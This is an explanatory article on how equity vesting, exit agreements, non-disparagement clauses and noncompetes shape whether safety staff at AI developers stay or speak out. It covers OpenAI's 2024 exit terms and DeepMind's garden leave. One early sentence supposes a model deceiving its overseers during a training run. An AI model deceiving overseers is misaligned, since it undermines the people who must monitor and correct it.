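# Retention, rotation and control of safety-relevant staff at AI developers

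## Safety-relevant staff and the terms that bind them

Safety-relevant staff are employees whose work assesses, reduces or reveals the dangers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, employ them on much the same terms as other technology workers. Part of their pay is a stake in the company, their contracts bind them to secrecy, many of the foreigners among them need the employer to sponsor their visas, and in the United States the employer can dismiss most of them at any time. These terms affect whether they stay, which team they work in and whether they talk about what they have seen. A term's effect on whether they stay often differs from its effect on whether they talk.

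### Who they are

Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Safeguards engineers build the filters and monitors that block misuse. Security engineers guard against theft of the model weights, the files of numbers that hold what a model has learned. Preparedness staff work out which test results should delay or stop a release. Policy staff write the company's safety commitments and deal with governments.

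Capability researchers, who work to make models more powerful, count as safety-relevant staff when they see hazards in their own work. Someone supervising a training run may notice a model deceiving its overseers weeks before any evaluator gets access to it, so job titles are a poor guide to who knows about hazards.

Legislators have differed on which AI staff to protect when they report dangers. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025 on the most powerful AI systems, protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, that phrase could be read broadly to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of model weights can count as a critical safety incident,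 or narrowly to include only part of the safety team. Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but legislators cut the list in the last weeks before passage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Congress had not passed by August 2026, would cover every current or former employee and independent contractor, whatever their role. It would therefore cover a capability researcher who reports a lawful but serious danger, whom the California provision quite possibly leaves out.

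Head counts have the same problem. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* published an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figure too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. If so, there are more safety staff than a search by job title can find, and more of them work in teams that outsiders would not think to ask about.

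Some of the people best placed to see a hazard are not employees of the developer. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the Senate bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point to researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who test models before release under a partnership with the developer. These researchers have no shares in the developer to forfeit, but the developer can withdraw their access to the model.

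### What a developer loses when they go

When safety staff leave, the most obvious loss is knowledge. Much of what they know is rarely written down, such as which test a model only narrowly passed or why the team set aside an odd result. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* observes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional memory and teams that stay together for long periods. Frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. There are few frontier researchers, so finding a replacement may take a long time.

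A developer can also lose an internal check. Boards of directors now have a formal role in some model release decisions, but they get most of their information from the managers whose decisions they are supposed to review. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that this gap can be extremely consequential and that directors need independent information. Staff who run the tests can supply some of it, but the paper warns that they may hold back because their values conflict with their loyalty or they fear retaliation. An evaluator who stays for years but never objects preserves knowledge without providing a check, so low turnover alone does not show that the check works.

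Safety-relevant staff have information that outsiders can get from few other sources. Anthropic conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. Regulators have limited occasion to look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, noted that a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 has since made such a breach reportable when a large developer in California commits it, but somebody still has to report it, and the people who would know about it work for the developer.

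Hired outside reviewers also depend on safety-relevant staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives two reasons why staff might censor themselves in front of these reviewers. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, and they may share in the reward for a successful release or a rising company valuation. The paper cites experimental work in which groups behaved more dishonestly when rewards were collective.

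### The powers to keep, to move and to control

An employer can make it harder for staff to leave, mainly through equity. Staff who leave give up the equity they have yet to earn, and the company has a say over when they may sell the equity they already hold. A noncompete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time, rules out the most obvious next job. Garden leave has a similar effect, because the company pays a departing employee who does no work and may not join another employer. Sponsorship, the employer's legal backing for a foreign employee's work visa or permanent residence, ties the employee's right to live in the country to one job.

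A manager can transfer an alignment researcher to product work, or close a team and offer its members other posts. The safety work can then stop without anyone resigning, and the company's retention figures will not show the change.

Employers control what staff disclose through non-disclosure agreements and non-disparagement clauses, backed by discipline and dismissal. The Senate bill's list of forbidden reprisals is a fair summary of the means available to them: discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment. Visa sponsorship keeps people in place and also makes dismissal more frightening because, as Gitau and colleagues write, an employee on a visa who risks the job by speaking also risks the right to remain in the country.

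### How the equity works

Much of the pay at AI developers is equity, meaning a share in the ownership of a company or a right that tracks the value of such a share. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic, with median total pay of about $557,000 a year and 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. These figures come from whoever chose to submit them, so they indicate only a rough scale.

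Companies seldom hand over such a stake all at once. Vesting is the schedule on which granted equity becomes the employee's own, and a vesting cliff is the minimum time she must stay before any of it does. Suppose a company grants a new evaluator equity worth $1.2 million, vesting monthly over four years with a one-year cliff, a common pattern in American technology firms. If she resigns after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant, $300,000, vests at once, and another $25,000 vests each month after that. If she leaves at the end of the second year, she keeps $600,000 and gives up the other $600,000. Many companies make new grants every year, so their employees usually have unvested equity to lose.

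The grant often takes the form of restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once stated conditions are met. The usual condition is a period of employment. Private companies often add another, such as a stock market listing, so an employee can work the full four years and still have no shares to sell.

Shares in a private company have no open market. Staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale to approved buyers, and the company largely decides when it happens, who can take part and how much each person can sell. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) regard this dependence as an unusual source of leverage for the employer. A stock market listing reduces the dependence only gradually, because insiders commonly face a lock-up, a period after the listing when they cannot sell some or all of their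 shares.

Employees who resign normally lose their unvested equity and keep their vested equity. A contract can change this, for instance by letting the company cancel vested equity or exclude former employees from tender offers. OpenAI's exit terms put vested equity at risk until 2024.

### Secrecy, criticism and dismissal

A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to reveal the employer's confidential information, such as test results, model designs or customer names. Most companies with trade secrets use one, and a developer whose model weights are worth stealing has good reason to. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even when it relies only on public facts. If a former evaluator reads her former employer's published safety report and writes that the company released the model too early, she breaks a non-disparagement clause but not a non-disclosure agreement,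 because she has revealed nothing confidential.

Either term can silence people even when it cannot lawfully bind them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the United States Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know when the agreements are unenforceable. Employees who do know may still be unwilling to pay for a lawsuit to prove it.

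Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means that either the employer or the employee can end it at any time, without notice or a reason, unless a contract says otherwise. The employer is also largely free to change an employee's duties, manager or team. Statutes forbid dismissal for certain reasons, including race and retaliation for some kinds of report. An employee who suspects such a reason has to bring a claim, and she has little to disprove if the company gave a vague explanation or none. She is free to resign, but equity or a visa may keep her in the job.

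### Exit and voice

The standard way of thinking about these choices comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more of a chance. Easy exit can drain an organisation of the members most likely to complain, but a complaint also carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave.

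Staff at an AI developer can stay and object, stay and keep quiet, leave without comment, or leave and publish. Pay and contract terms attach a financial cost to each choice, and two quantities account for most of that cost.

**Cost of leaving** = forfeited equity + pay lost while waiting + expected immigration loss − gain from the next job

**Cost of speaking** = value put at risk × chance that the employer acts

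The expected immigration loss is the chance of losing the right to stay in the country multiplied by what that right is worth to the employee. The gain from the next job can include non-monetary benefits, such as better access to computing power or more research freedom, if the employee can put a rough price on them. If the cost of leaving is negative, the employee would be better off leaving.

The harder part of estimating the risk of speaking out is judging how likely the employer is to retaliate. Beri and Baker's (2026) *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent of them suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered career damage (the ranges reflect missing information). These rates are a poor guide to what an ordinary employee faces, because Beri and Baker drew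 their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and fierce reprisal helps make a case notable. Whatever the true rate, employees act on their own estimate of the risk, and fear of retaliation weighed against reporting in over 40 per cent of the cases.

A hypothetical evaluator has $1,000,000 of unvested equity and $2,000,000 of vested shares. If she resigned, she would forfeit the unvested equity and spend three months without pay, losing another $75,000. She estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing her right to stay in the country, which she values at $500,000, so her expected loss is $50,000. Her next job would be worth $400,000 more to her than her current one. Her net cost of leaving is therefore $725,000, which doesn't include the vested shares because she would keep them.

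Suppose she has left and wants to criticise the company. A lawsuit over confidentiality would cost her $200,000 to defend, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of one, so her expected cost of speaking is $20,000. If she spoke while still in the job, the company could dismiss her as well as sue. She would not have chosen to leave, so the whole $725,000 would also be at risk, and her expected cost would be 10 per cent of $925,000, or $92,500. The table shows what happens when the company changes one term and everything else stays the same.

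| Terms | Cost of leaving | Cost of speaking after she has left | Cost of speaking while employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $725,000 | $20,000 | $92,500 |
| With a further $500,000 of unvested equity | $1,225,000 | $20,000 | $142,500 |
| With a clause that cancels her vested shares if she criticises the company | $725,000 | $220,000 | $292,500 |

The extra grant makes resigning much more expensive, but it doesn't change what she risks by speaking afterwards, because she has already lost the unvested equity by then. The clause adds nothing to the cost of resigning quietly, but makes criticizing the company after leaving eleven times as expensive. These effects are harder to separate for someone still in the job, because anything they would lose if dismissed is also a reason to keep quiet. A rival company could cover her cost of leaving by adding $725,000 to its offer, but the clause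 would still apply when she started the new job.

The formulas leave out some of what motivates people. An employee who holds shares may lose money when her disclosure lowers their value, even if the company does not retaliate. Conscience, on the other hand, encourages disclosure. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to act partly from moral motives, and most of them suffered for it.

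## OpenAI's exit agreements and vested equity

Staff who resign usually lose only the equity they have not yet earned. Jacob Coxon, for instance, quit Anthropic in September 2026 before any of his equity had vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could also lose their vested equity unless they signed a contract promising never to criticise the company. Equity often made up most of what OpenAI's staff expected to earn, and many learned of the condition only when they left.

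### What the documents provided

Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024 and published key documents five days later. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which work much like shares, through a separate holding company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Under these papers, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days, promising not to bring legal claims against the company. The papers also let the company reduce the vested units to zero for anyone it dismissed, and let it alone decide who could sell units in a tender offer.

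The termination letter that OpenAI sent each leaver repeated this condition and the 60-day deadline. In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one of these leavers asked for another week to read them, a company representative repeated the seven-day limit. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

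The release contained more than a promise not to sue. According to the first Vox story, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it banned signers from ever criticizing OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Signers who later broke the terms could still lose all their vested equity.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the clauses. Departing staff promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and not to make disparaging or derogatory statements in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The quoted wording has no exception for true statements. A breach made them liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit. Under the post's initial interpretation, another clause, on interference with OpenAI's business relationships, forbade anything that might make the company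 less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. The post includes his objection but does not resolve the disagreement.

It is doubtful that a court would have upheld the contract, because OpenAI gave leavers nothing in return for a lifetime of silence except the vested equity they had already earned. Beth Barnes signed when she left and later became head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She wrote under the LessWrong post that her lawyers had since told her the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A leaver who had seven days to sign and no lawyer was unlikely to learn this in time.

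### Why a ban on selling could hurt as much as cancellation

One departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that no longer mentioned cancelling his units. Under the new terms, if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales that OpenAI arranged while it remained a private company. He would therefore keep his units but have almost no way to turn them into money.

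CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) explained that tender offers were the only way to get money for the units in the near term, because OpenAI had no stock market listing in prospect and was too expensive for most buyers to acquire. OpenAI had held three tender rounds by then, in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Even someone eligible for every round might wait almost two years for a chance to sell.

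The loss is easy to estimate for the hypothetical evaluator of the previous section, who has $2,000,000 of vested shares. Suppose her former employer bars her from every tender offer. She thinks the company has a 40 per cent chance of listing its shares in seven years, and that if it doesn't, she will never be able to sell. Money that arrives in seven years is worth about half as much to her as money now.

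**Value of barred shares** = current value × chance of another way to sell × discount for the wait

If the share price doesn't change, this comes to $2,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.5, or $400,000. The ban has cost her $1,600,000, four-fifths of what cancellation would have cost, yet the company could truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. A rising share price would reduce her loss.

Former staff who signed everything still had worse terms than their old colleagues. In at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and they typically sold months later. People who had joined a competitor could not take part in the official tender and sold through separate private deals. OpenAI's reason, given in an internal document that CNBC saw, was that the law requires a company to give all the buyers and sellers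 in a tender the same information, which had included detailed finances and unannounced agreements with Microsoft. That is a fair reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it does not explain why someone who had left to teach or to work for a charity should face a lower limit, or why a seller should first have to promise not to criticise the company.

Another clause let the company buy out a former employee whenever it wished, at "Fair Market Value". This alarmed people because, each time they received units, they had told the tax authorities that the grant's fair market value was $0. Former employees asked whether they could lose everything. A unit worth nothing when granted can later become valuable, so the value reported for tax did not determine what OpenAI would have to pay. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

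Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was using tough tactics but was "far from the only company" to do so, since private companies usually keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares. His point applies better to the sale limits and the buyout clause than to the demand for silence.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later without signing the exit agreement. Time magazine puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo's own account gives no dollar figure. He wrote on LessWrong that it was unclear how to value the equity, but it was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He was replying in a thread that the user simeon_c had started to ask whether donors might repay some of the loss.

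Another reader asked whether the family had $100 and gave up $85, or had $15 and gave up $85, and he chose the second. The equity was therefore worth between five and six times everything else the family owned. If Time's figure is also right, they had roughly $350,000 left. Any dollar figure is an estimate, because the price of the units depended on the next sale.

By refusing the exit agreement, Kokotajlo kept the right to give his opinion of the company and to draw critical conclusions from public facts. He explained that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him, so he could not, for example, publish internal test results. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, but he wanted to remain free to speak.

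Readers of the thread disagreed about whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. One argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety, especially in policy posts, so refusing to sign had kept Kokotajlo eligible for such roles as well as satisfying his conscience. Another suggested funding a lawsuit instead of compensating individuals. A court ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would have helped every former employee, including those who could not afford to refuse.

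The threat was more effective against people who were less well off or had nobody to consult. Vox found that most former employees who initially resisted gave in under pressure.

### The apology, the signatures and the release

On 18 May, the day after the first story, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He accepted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

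The documents of 22 May made this harder to believe. Altman's name was on the incorporation papers that gave the company its powers over vested units, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a termination letter with the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. But his signatures show only that he approved the papers, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading them closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

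In a declaration filed in April 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how involved he was (Fortune, 2025). Markov had been in a position to hear what Altman told staff, but when he made the declaration he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.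 Mutual clauses probably come from individual negotiations, often after a dispute, so the exception may have left some of the people with the most to say still bound. OpenAI did not say how many former employees had mutual clauses.

The memo did not change the company's control over equity sales. In late May one former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances. He was still waiting for an answer when CNBC reported on 11 June. OpenAI changed its rules on equity sales later that month, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The table compares the old and new terms.

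| Matter | Before May 2024 | After the changes of May and June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested units of a leaver who does not sign | OpenAI could cancel them after 60 days | OpenAI promised never to cancel them |
| Criticism by former staff | Forbidden for life | OpenAI dropped the ban, except in mutual clauses |
| Forced sale at fair market value | At the company's discretion | OpenAI promised not to enforce the clause |
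| Sale limit in a tender offer | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff in at least two rounds | The same limit for everyone |
| Former staff who work for competitors | Separate private sales | The same tender as other former staff |
| Donation of units to charity | Likely for current staff only | Not addressed |

OpenAI still gives current employees one advantage, filling their orders first if people want to sell more equity than investors have agreed to buy.

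The exit terms also affected current employees, and gave one who resigned in early June a reason to leave. He wrote in a company-wide chat channel that the news had shocked and angered him and that leadership's explanations had completely broken his trust. He asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop advanced AI responsibly after the company had threatened its own departing staff.

### Whether an unused threat silences people

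OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any vested equity, and none of the former employees in the published accounts claims that it did. But the threat of cancellation could still silence people, because they had to decide whether to speak before they knew what the company would do. As the hypothetical evaluator's case showed, even a small chance of losing vested shares can deter criticism, so OpenAI could discourage it without ever carrying out the threat. The ban on mentioning the agreement helped, since it prevented former staff from discussing it with each other and finding out that nobody had lost any equity.

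OpenAI also said in its defence that all eligible current and former staff had been able to sell their equity at the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. The price may well have been the same, but some could sell more than others, and at least one former employee had a letter telling him he would not be eligible to sell at all.

The number of people the terms silenced is hard to establish. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported a release. The estimate comes from an incomplete list of former staff, not from signed agreements. The count of five may also miss people who were released but did not say so publicly. One former employee wrote in reply that OpenAI had freed him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on revealing the agreement, so he kept quiet about his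 release until he had asked the company for permission to mention it. Another had received a differently worded email saying that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement.

The same post noted that some former OpenAI staff had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. If they had signed, they might have been judging a company they were bound not to criticise, and nobody outside could know. A commenter replied that people in such roles avoid public attacks on companies anyway and often have to give up their shares. Another answered that their usual restraint makes an undisclosed personal incentive more serious, because a great deal may depend on the rare occasions when they do feel compelled to criticise.

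Barnes's testimony is the best evidence that the financial threat did not deter everyone. She wrote that fear of penalties had never affected her decisions, that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable factual criticism, and that it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her from selling it. She had sold all of it in 2023. She did feel restricted in criticising AI companies, but for other reasons. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person saw on the inside, companies can informally punish critics or make life harder for their friends who still work there, and she wanted to be known as a neutral researcher. People who have sold their shares and are willing to post under their own names are likely to be less afraid than the rest, so her case cannot be treated as typical of all 500.

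Research on ordinary firms suggests that such agreements do hold information back. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr used new laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey as a natural experiment. The laws stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. After they took effect, workers gave their employers lower ratings and shared more negative information on Glassdoor, a website for company reviews, which implies that the agreements had been suppressing some of it.

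The comparison with OpenAI is loose. A Glassdoor review is anonymous and takes a few minutes to write, whereas a former safety researcher who describes a flawed evaluation is easy to identify and may have millions of dollars at stake, which would suggest a stronger effect at OpenAI. But the three state laws dealt with unlawful conduct, and much of what worries safety staff is legal. A similar law would free them to report harassment but leave them unsure whether they could describe a rushed safety test.

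### The demand for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account while governments lack effective oversight. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four of the current ones signed anonymously.

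The letter asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
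4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The first request was a direct response to OpenAI's exit papers, and OpenAI had already conceded most of it by then. The last was far more ambitious because it would have limited the ordinary confidentiality agreements that Barnes thought mattered more. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge a risk and publish something useful to a rival or an attacker. The signatories partly addressed this objection by agreeing to report first through the anonymous process they had requested, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted to stay free to report to the public. The letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

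Other insiders turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, who had already filed a formal complaint. They relied on an SEC rule that forbids anyone to impede the reporting of possible securities violations, including through a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can break this rule even if the company never enforces it, so OpenAI's record of not cancelling equity would not have been a defence.

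The SEC would not say whether it had received the complaint. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* noted that the agency had already penalised other companies for agreements it thought might discourage reports. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. He wanted documents showing what the company had changed, according to the Press Herald (2024). Grassley's office later cited restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

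### Exit terms since 2024

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, stated on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them into its severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. A severance agreement normally gives a departing employee extra money in return for promises, so someone who refused would have lost that payment. McCandlish conceded that routine use of the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since June. He added that people who had already signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

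In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment of this kind to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Anthropic could still use non-disparagement clauses, but they could not prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. This is narrower than OpenAI's promise to remove the clauses from its standard papers, since Anthropic could still bar a former employee from, for example, criticising how it treats its staff. It is clearer on secrecy, which was the part of OpenAI's release that confused people most.

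Much less is public about the other large developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Such a policy explains how staff can report concerns, but it does not necessarily show what departing employees have to sign. Outsiders would probably learn of a harsh exit clause at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI through a leak, as they did at OpenAI.

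Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had loosened the terms for its December 2024 tender offer, and that three Anthropic leaders who had once worked at OpenAI, including chief executive Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned. Under the earlier rules, they would have had to sell separately because they worked for a competitor. In August 2025, current and former OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares to a group of investors, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025).

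The company still decided when its staff could sell or give away their units. In November 2025, OpenAI prepared a new round of charitable donations, which had been on hold since 2022, and a source quoted by HR Grapevine (2025) still recalled the old fear of losing vested equity over a critical remark. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company. He was "stressing" about vested equity that he could not yet sell, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

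## Noncompetes and garden leave at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's exit terms let departing staff join a rival but penalized them for criticizing the company. Google DeepMind is based in London, where an employer can delay a departing researcher's next job. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing four former employees, that many of DeepMind's UK staff had to wait about six months before joining a competitor, and that some senior staff had to wait up to twelve months, often on full pay.

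### The complaint and Google's defence

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the restrictions applied especially to people working on important projects such as Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. One former employee asked who would want to sign somebody who could not start for a year, and called the delay "forever in AI".

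Google answered that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". It did not say how many of its staff have noncompetes.

A month earlier, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, had written on X that every week someone from DeepMind contacted him "in despair", asking how to escape their notice period and noncompete. He called the practice an abuse of power and told staff not to sign such contracts. Microsoft was recruiting from DeepMind at the time, so he had an interest in the matter, and weekly messages could come from a small fraction of the staff. But his account fits what the four former employees told Business Insider.

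### How the waiting time adds up

Under UK law, the wait can combine separate restrictions:

1. The employee resigns and her notice period begins. She is still employed and still paid.
2. The employer may put her on garden leave for some or all of the notice period, though it normally needs a clause in the contract to do so.
3. Her employment ends and the noncompete begins. She may now work, but not for a competitor. UK law does not require the employer to pay her during this period, as Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* explains.
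4. Many contracts shorten the noncompete by the time she has already spent on garden leave.

**Time away from competitors** = notice period + noncompete − garden leave that the contract deducts

A senior researcher with three months' notice and a twelve-month noncompete might spend her whole notice period on garden leave. She can join a rival twelve months after resigning if her contract deducts that leave from the noncompete, or after fifteen months if it doesn't. Press reports often call the whole paid absence garden leave, but legally the term covers only the part before her employment ends. During that time she still owes her employer the loyalty of an employee, and her equity may keep vesting if the grant terms allow it.

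English courts treat a noncompete as void for restraint of trade unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Eversheds Sutherland's *The UK Government Signals Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026) lists confidential information, customer relationships and workforce stability among these interests. The courts can delete words from a clause that is too wide, but they will not write in a shorter period, so an employer that drafts too broadly may have no enforceable noncompete.

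Google could plausibly meet this test for a researcher who knows how the next Gemini model works. Six months is also an ordinary length. In its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade estimates that around 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically of about six months. Courts are likely to find a noncompete longer than twelve months reasonable only in exceptional circumstances, so DeepMind's longest reported restrictions are near the limit. Google's appeal to market standards is fair for most of the staff concerned, but weaker for the most senior.

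Few employees will find out whether a court would enforce their noncompete, because the loser of a case generally pays the winner's legal costs and a new employer may not wait for the verdict. In a YouGov survey that the department cites, around half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete.

Full pay doesn't remove the cost of waiting. The hypothetical evaluator's cost of leaving was $725,000, assuming three unpaid months at $25,000 each and a next job worth $400,000 more to her. The table shows that cost if she must wait twelve months instead, both when the new employer keeps the offer open and when it doesn't.

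| Twelve-month wait | Offer stays open | Offer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| On full pay | $650,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Without pay | $950,000 | $1,350,000 |

If the offer stays open, a paid year costs her less than the original three unpaid months. If it lapses, a year's salary would not make up for the loss. The former employee who called a year "forever" was describing this loss.

### Which jobs count as competing

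A safety researcher may want to leave for a government body that tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or for a non-profit evaluator such as METR. A typical noncompete bars work for a business that competes with the part of the company where the employee worked. Neither organisation sells AI models, so neither would normally count as a competitor. To enforce a clause wide enough to cover them, Google would have to explain to a court what commercial interest it was protecting.

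A non-profit can still be a competitor. OpenAI began as a non-profit and competed with DeepMind for researchers from the start. Garden leave is stricter than a noncompete, because a researcher still serving her notice cannot start even at a public institute unless Google agrees.

The restriction thus tends to steer safety staff away from rival developers and towards government and charities. That may be good for outside oversight, but it is bad for a rival developer that needs an experienced evaluator before its next release, and for that release's users.

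How long a wait is reasonable depends partly on how fast the researcher's knowledge ages. A test score for an unreleased model loses most of its commercial value once the model is out and outsiders can run the test. A way round a safeguard stays dangerous until someone fixes the safeguard, and a good method for detecting deception may be useful for years. Google's publication delays give a hint of its own estimate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. If six months is long enough to hold back a paper that anyone can then read, it is hard to see why a researcher who remembers the same work should have to wait twelve. Google could answer that a senior researcher also knows about plans and failed experiments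 that are never published.

What a safety researcher knows about her managers, such as how they reacted to a bad test result, barely goes out of date. A noncompete does not stop her from talking about it, but being paid while she waits gives her something to lose. If the evaluator has just begun a year on full pay and could forfeit all of it by criticising the company, she risks another $300,000 on top of the $200,000 lawsuit. At a 10 per cent chance that the company acts, her expected cost of speaking rises from $20,000 to $50,000, then falls over the year as she has less pay left to lose.

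### A lifetime ban on criticism

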